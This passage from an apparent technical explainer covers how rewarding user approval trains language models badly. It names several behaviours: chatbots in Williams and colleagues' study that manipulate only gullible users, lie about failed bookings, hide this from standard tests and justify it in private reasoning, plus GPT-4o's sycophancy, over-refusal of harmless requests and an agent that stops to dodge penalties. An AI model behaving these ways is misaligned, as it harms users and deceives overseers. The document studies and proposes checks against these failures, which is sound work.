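OpenAI doesn't give the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down ratings or say how heavily it weighted them. The episode is therefore evidence about rewarding a model for users' approval, but only indirect evidence about imbalance between the two labels.

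Four kinds of check took place before the release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | No release test for sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels in use | Some testers thought its behaviour was slightly off |
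| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

The user trial was a poor check on this problem because it counted the same kind of rating that training had rewarded. A model trained to get thumbs-ups should get more of them, whether or not its answers have improved. The expert testers came closest to noticing the problem, but OpenAI released the update because the other results were positive, and later called that decision wrong.

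OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, and to give hands-on testing more weight. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That may help, but Meta had chosen heart reactions partly because they correlated with continued use, and its chatbot still learned to say goodbye because doing so earned hearts.

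### Models that manipulate only the users who reward it

A model can also misbehave with just a few of its users, which is harder to notice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already been through safety training, on simulated ratings. In each round, another language model played the users and rated their conversations with the chatbot. The researchers then used KTO to train the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, and used the updated chatbot to generate conversations for the next round.

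The researchers wrote about 128,000 starting situations in four settings.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish and leave out the consequences |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
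| Advice about trying something harmful | A user who goes ahead and enjoys it | To play down the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

Before this training, the chatbot behaved well almost everywhere except in some advice conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed it too.

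In a further experiment with the therapy setting, only some users, called "gameable", rewarded harmful encouragement. The researchers gave these users backgrounds that made them seem gullible, and gave the others backgrounds that made them seem independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement while behaving properly with everyone else. The result held when the backgrounds didn't mention gullibility.

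Even if only 2% of users are gameable, a model can earn more reward by treating them differently. Suppose these users give +1 for harmful encouragement and −1 for honest advice, and the other 98% do the reverse. Giving everyone honest advice earns 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 on average, and encouraging everyone earns −0.96. Telling the two groups apart and giving each the response it prefers earns 1. The extra 0.04 is small, but no other part of the reward offsets it. An auditor who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a gameable user.

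Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no effect from the training, even when every user was gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot scored the same as it had before training. General test prompts lack the cues that trigger the behaviour.

Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into the training. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the total, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have believed the remedy had worked.

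The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions was clearly the best, including one that used the removed conversations as negative examples. With screening, the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead steered users away from booking, a behaviour that GPT-4o-mini was worse at recognising.

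Reading the chatbot's reasoning doesn't reliably expose the problem either. When the researchers let a trained chatbot reason privately before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user.

The ratings in this study came from a simulation designed to reward manipulation, and the researchers call the advice setting unrealistic. Later failures reported with real users were milder. GPT-4o became too agreeable and Meta's chatbot said goodbye too often, but neither company reported a model that singled out vulnerable people. However, OpenAI's account doesn't describe a test that would have detected this.

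Reducing flattery can leave a different fault in place. Anthropic reports that sycophancy fell markedly between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, except for "wet blanket" responses. A test for flattery alone would miss a model that discourages every idea.

### How over-refusal arises

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. Refusing is a safe response to any harmful prompt, and the same short apology works for all of them. If the reward measures only safety, a model loses no reward by giving that apology to every prompt.

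Some of the first assistants trained with RLHF avoided harm by evading the question. Zhou, Ji and colleagues cite 2022 work on this in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (2025) and reproduce the effect. They trained two small models with PPO on people's judgments about which of two responses was safer. A separate reward model scored how useful the trained models' answers were, and GPT-4 compared the safety of those answers with that of the starting model's answers.

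| Model and training | Usefulness | Spread of usefulness scores | Safety wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, before | −3.45 | 3.20 | – |
| Gemma-2B, ordinary reward model | −9.57 | 0.79 | 59% |
| Gemma-2B, word-by-word rewards | −4.14 | 3.01 | 88% |
| Llama2-7B, before | −2.65 | 3.49 | – |
| Llama2-7B, ordinary reward model | −12.23 | 1.25 | 60% |
| Llama2-7B, word-by-word rewards | −4.03 | 2.74 | 81% |

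With an ordinary reward model, both models converged on stock refusals. Usefulness fell sharply, and the scores varied less because the answers were more alike. Safety improved only a little.

The better results came from a reward model that learned to rewrite a rejected response as the preferred one. Words in the policy's answer earn +1 as long as they match the rewrite. After the first mismatch, further mismatches earn −1 and matches earn 0. A response that begins well and then gives dangerous instructions therefore still earns reward for the good part. The test used no human judges, and the models are old and small by current standards.

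Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, train on harmless prompts alongside harmful ones to stop the model from refusing everything. They reward helpfulness on harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, the model earns up to 0.3 for exploring a harmful interpretation in its reasoning and up to 1 for a safe final answer. The idea is that thinking through the harmful reading helps the model tell when a request is innocent.

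When Kim and Kumar applied the combined reward to the whole response, the reasoning became more and more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately prevented this. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model achieved the best balance between safety and over-refusal among the open models of its size that they compared. All the reward schemes they tested included harmless prompts, so the comparison doesn't measure how much those prompts contribute.

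### Measuring over-refusal in current models

Researchers measure over-refusal with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses 962 prompts from the OR-Bench benchmark and 214 from another benchmark, XSTest. A language model labels each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. The over-refusal rate is the share of responses labeled as either kind of refusal.

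Searching for stock refusal phrases takes less effort than judging the responses themselves, but it is unreliable. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a phrase search across a mixed set of prompts gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while judging the responses gave 20.9%, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. Claude Opus 5 refuses in a more conversational style, so the search found 7.0% when the judged rate was 11.5%. The phrase search makes GPT-5 mini seem to refuse almost five times as often as Opus 5, but its judged rate is less than twice as high.

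Developers can also learn little about a model's safety from its refusal rate unless they measure harmful answers as well. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models with downloadable parameters, most of them older and smaller than the current leaders. The correlation between the models' refusal rates and their rates of harmful answers was practically zero (−0.03). The table gives some results for OR-Bench.

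| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Qwen does well on both measures, so a model can be safe without over-refusing. Airavata refuses two in five harmless prompts and still gives many harmful answers.

Developers of newer models report very little over-refusal. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on a model released in 2025, gives refusal rates on harmless requests of 0.23% for Opus 4.5, 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests across 16 subject areas and seven languages, with and without the standing instructions used on the Claude website.

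| Model | Harmless requests refused, alone | Harmless requests refused, website | Harmful requests handled safely, alone | Harmful requests handled safely, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

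The website's instructions made every model safer. They also made every model refuse more harmless requests, but only by one percentage point at most.

The outside test of Opus 5 gave very different results. On OR-Bench-Hard, a selection of difficult prompts, the model itself refused 6.2% of the prompts, and a separate classifier blocked another 17.4% before they reached the model. The classifier caused about three-quarters of the apparent over-refusal. Anthropic's figures come from different prompts and leave out the extra safeguards it uses in production.

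The remedy for a mistaken refusal depends on which system made it, because retraining the policy can't change a decision made by a separate classifier. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the safeguards around Fable 5 triggered in under 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. That figure includes justified interventions, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false alarm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model rarely refuses harmless requests but that Anthropic is still working to reduce its classifiers' false alarms.

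Coding agents show more of a trade-off. In Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious security requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones. Of the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often. Al Hasan and Biswas found no such trade-off across models from many developers, but those models differ in so many other ways that the overall correlation could easily hide a trade-off within one developer's models.

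### Lopsidedness behind a balanced total

A log with equal numbers of approvals and rejections can still be lopsided. Suppose eleven programmers produce 500 of each, but one strict programmer supplies 450 of the rejections and the other ten supply 5 each. A common measure of concentration is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares:

1 / (0.90² + 10 × 0.01²) = 1.2.

In effect, the rejections come from about one person. A reward model could predict most of them by recognising that programmer's projects, without learning what makes a command unacceptable.

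An imbalance in severity is just as easy to miss. Suppose 490 of the 500 rejections concern unnecessary commands and 10 concern dangerous ones. A reward model that catches 90% of the unnecessary commands but 20% of the dangerous ones still catches 89% overall.

Al Hasan and Biswas measured a similar concentration of refusals by topic. On ToxiGen, a benchmark about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latino people. A related model refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Protection was weaker elsewhere, and Airavata gave harmful answers to 8.99% of toxic prompts about mental disability.

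These refusals come from finished models, so they don't prove that the training labels were lopsided. But earlier research on toxicity classifiers, which Al Hasan and Biswas cite, traced similar false alarms to skewed training data.

Comparing refusal rates across topics requires adjusting for the share of toxic prompts in each. Suppose a model refuses 50% of toxic prompts and 5% of harmless ones, whatever group they mention. If 80% of the prompts about one group are toxic and 20% of those about another are, the raw refusal rates are 41% and 14%. Al Hasan and Biswas recalculate each group's rate using the same mix of toxic and harmless prompts. With an even mix, both groups in this example have a rate of 27.5%. In their data, the adjustment changed rates by up to 1.16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model.

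Averages for newer models also hide differences between topics. The few harmless requests that Opus 4.5 refused were mainly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Fable 5.1 handled harmful requests slightly less safely than Opus 5, and most of the difference came from questions about illegal drugs.

A benchmark can reveal imbalance between topics, but detecting imbalance between raters requires the log. Raters can also differ in accuracy, as the people who corrected the robot arm did in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues.

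### Seven checks in order

The checks begin with the data, because problems there are the cheapest to fix, and end with the finished model.

The developer can first count approvals and rejections by programmer, type of command and reason for rejection, to see whether most rejections come from one source. The developer can then train a small classifier on only the programmer's name and the type of command. If it reaches an AUROC of 0.85 and the full reward model reaches 0.87, the reward model has learned little about individual commands.

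The next check is to measure the reward model's error rate separately on approvals and rejections, which exposes a model that approves nearly everything. An ordinary test set would contain only a few of the log's 30 rejections. Cross-validation uses all 30 by dividing the log into five parts and testing each part with a model trained on the other four. If the models correctly identify 20 of the 30 rejections, the 95% confidence interval for the share they identify runs from about 49% to 81%, which is still wide but much narrower than a single small test set would give.

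Planted items with known answers catch mistakes in the labels themselves. Anthropic's swapped command tested people this way. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests models the same way, with 15 biology prompts. It gave each prompt to 19 models five times. A well-aligned model should refuse these prompts at least 95% of the time, but there are so few of them that a model that always answers one can score at most 93%. The benchmark also detects refusals partly by their phrasing, so it can miscount them.

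Planted items need to include cases where the model should go ahead, or a model that always refuses will get full marks. A different benchmark with the same name, *RefusalBench* (2025), tests question answering from supplied documents and reports false refusals and missed refusals separately. For the coding agent, a developer could write matched pairs of situations, such as a requested hard reset with unsaved work and the same reset with nothing to lose. The agent should stop or ask in the first case and go ahead in the second.

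During training, the developer should track the log-probabilities of approved and rejected actions separately, on examples kept out of training. Suppose the averages start at −10 for approved actions and −12 for rejected ones. If training moves them to −9 and −17, it has widened the gap from 2 to 8 as intended. If it moves them to −20 and −28, the gap is also 8, but approved actions have become about 22,000 times less likely. This drop is called likelihood displacement, and a chart of the gap alone would not show it. If the average for rejected actions keeps falling without levelling off, the model may be heading for the collapse seen when developers replay stored penalties.

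The fifth check is how often the model abstains, asks or refuses. A sudden change can mean that it has found a way to avoid penalties, as Composer did when it asked questions instead of making risky edits. The check needs many prompts, because a model that refuses 0.23% of harmless requests has a 10% chance of refusing none of 1,000 such requests. A lower rate isn't always better. Fable 5.1 abstained from factual questions less often than Claude Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones.

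A developer can check diversity by sampling perhaps 20 responses to each of a fixed set of prompts and counting the distinct approaches. This catches stock refusals and repeated phrases, including the goodbyes from Meta's chatbot. Entropy is easier to calculate, but Decugis and colleagues found that it can be a misleading measure of variety.

The last check is to compare approvals with judgments that weren't used in training. For the coding agent, a colleague could review 500 random actions from the old version and 500 from the new one, without knowing which is which. If the approval rate at the prompt rises from 97% to 99% while the colleague's falls from 95% to 90%, the agent has learned to get users to click "approve" for worse actions. The actions should come from real use, because unrelated test prompts can miss the problem, as they did with Williams and colleagues' chatbots. The sample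 should also include enough users from small groups.

If a language model judges the answers, it is worth using two models from different developers. The pair that Al Hasan and Biswas used gave very similar over-refusal rates but differed substantially on which answers were harmful.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, topic or severity supplies most rejections | A strict reviewer, or uneven supervision | Collect rejections from other sources, and balance labels within each topic | Sensible practice; BCO's weighting by prompt helped with simulated ratings |
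| The reward model accepts most rejected actions | Too few rejections | Add real rejections, or train on pairs of right and wrong steps | Experiments by Agrawal and colleagues support pairs for maths steps; adding rejections is sensible practice |
| People approve planted dangerous commands | Too many prompts, or tiredness | Show fewer prompts, and give hurried approvals less weight | Sensible practice |
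| Approved and rejected outputs both become less likely | Pairs that are too similar | Filter the pairs, or add a supervised term | Experiments by Razin and colleagues, with labels from models |
| Rejected outputs keep losing probability and answers break down | Repeated penalties on stored data | Fade old penalties, as TOPR does | Experiments on machine-marked maths |
| The model refuses more harmless requests | A reward for safety but none for helpfulness | Add harmless prompts, or reward parts of a response separately | Experiments by Kim and Kumar and Zhou and colleagues on small models |
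| The agent asks or stops more often | An outcome that avoids every penalty | Give every outcome a suitable reward | Cursor's report on Composer |
| Responses become more alike | Repeated rewards for a few answers | Give approvals less weight | Experiments by Zhu and colleagues on machine-marked maths |
| Ratings rise while an outside judgment falls | The model exploits its raters | Return to an earlier version, and give ratings less weight | OpenAI's rollback; filtering had mixed results for Williams and colleagues |

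The remedies with the strongest experimental support change how the policy learns, but most of that evidence comes from experiments on maths problems or with labels supplied by other models. Remedies for careless or unrepresentative raters are supported mainly by common sense. A developer could test one of these, discarding hurried approvals, by training two copies of a reward model, one on all approvals and one without the hurried ones, and comparing their errors on planted items.

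Remedies can also work against each other. A larger penalty for rejection discourages bad actions, but the agent will probably ask or stop more often. Giving approvals less weight to preserve variety has a similar effect. After combining several remedies, the developer should repeat all seven checks, because changes that passed individually can still fail in combination, as OpenAI's did.
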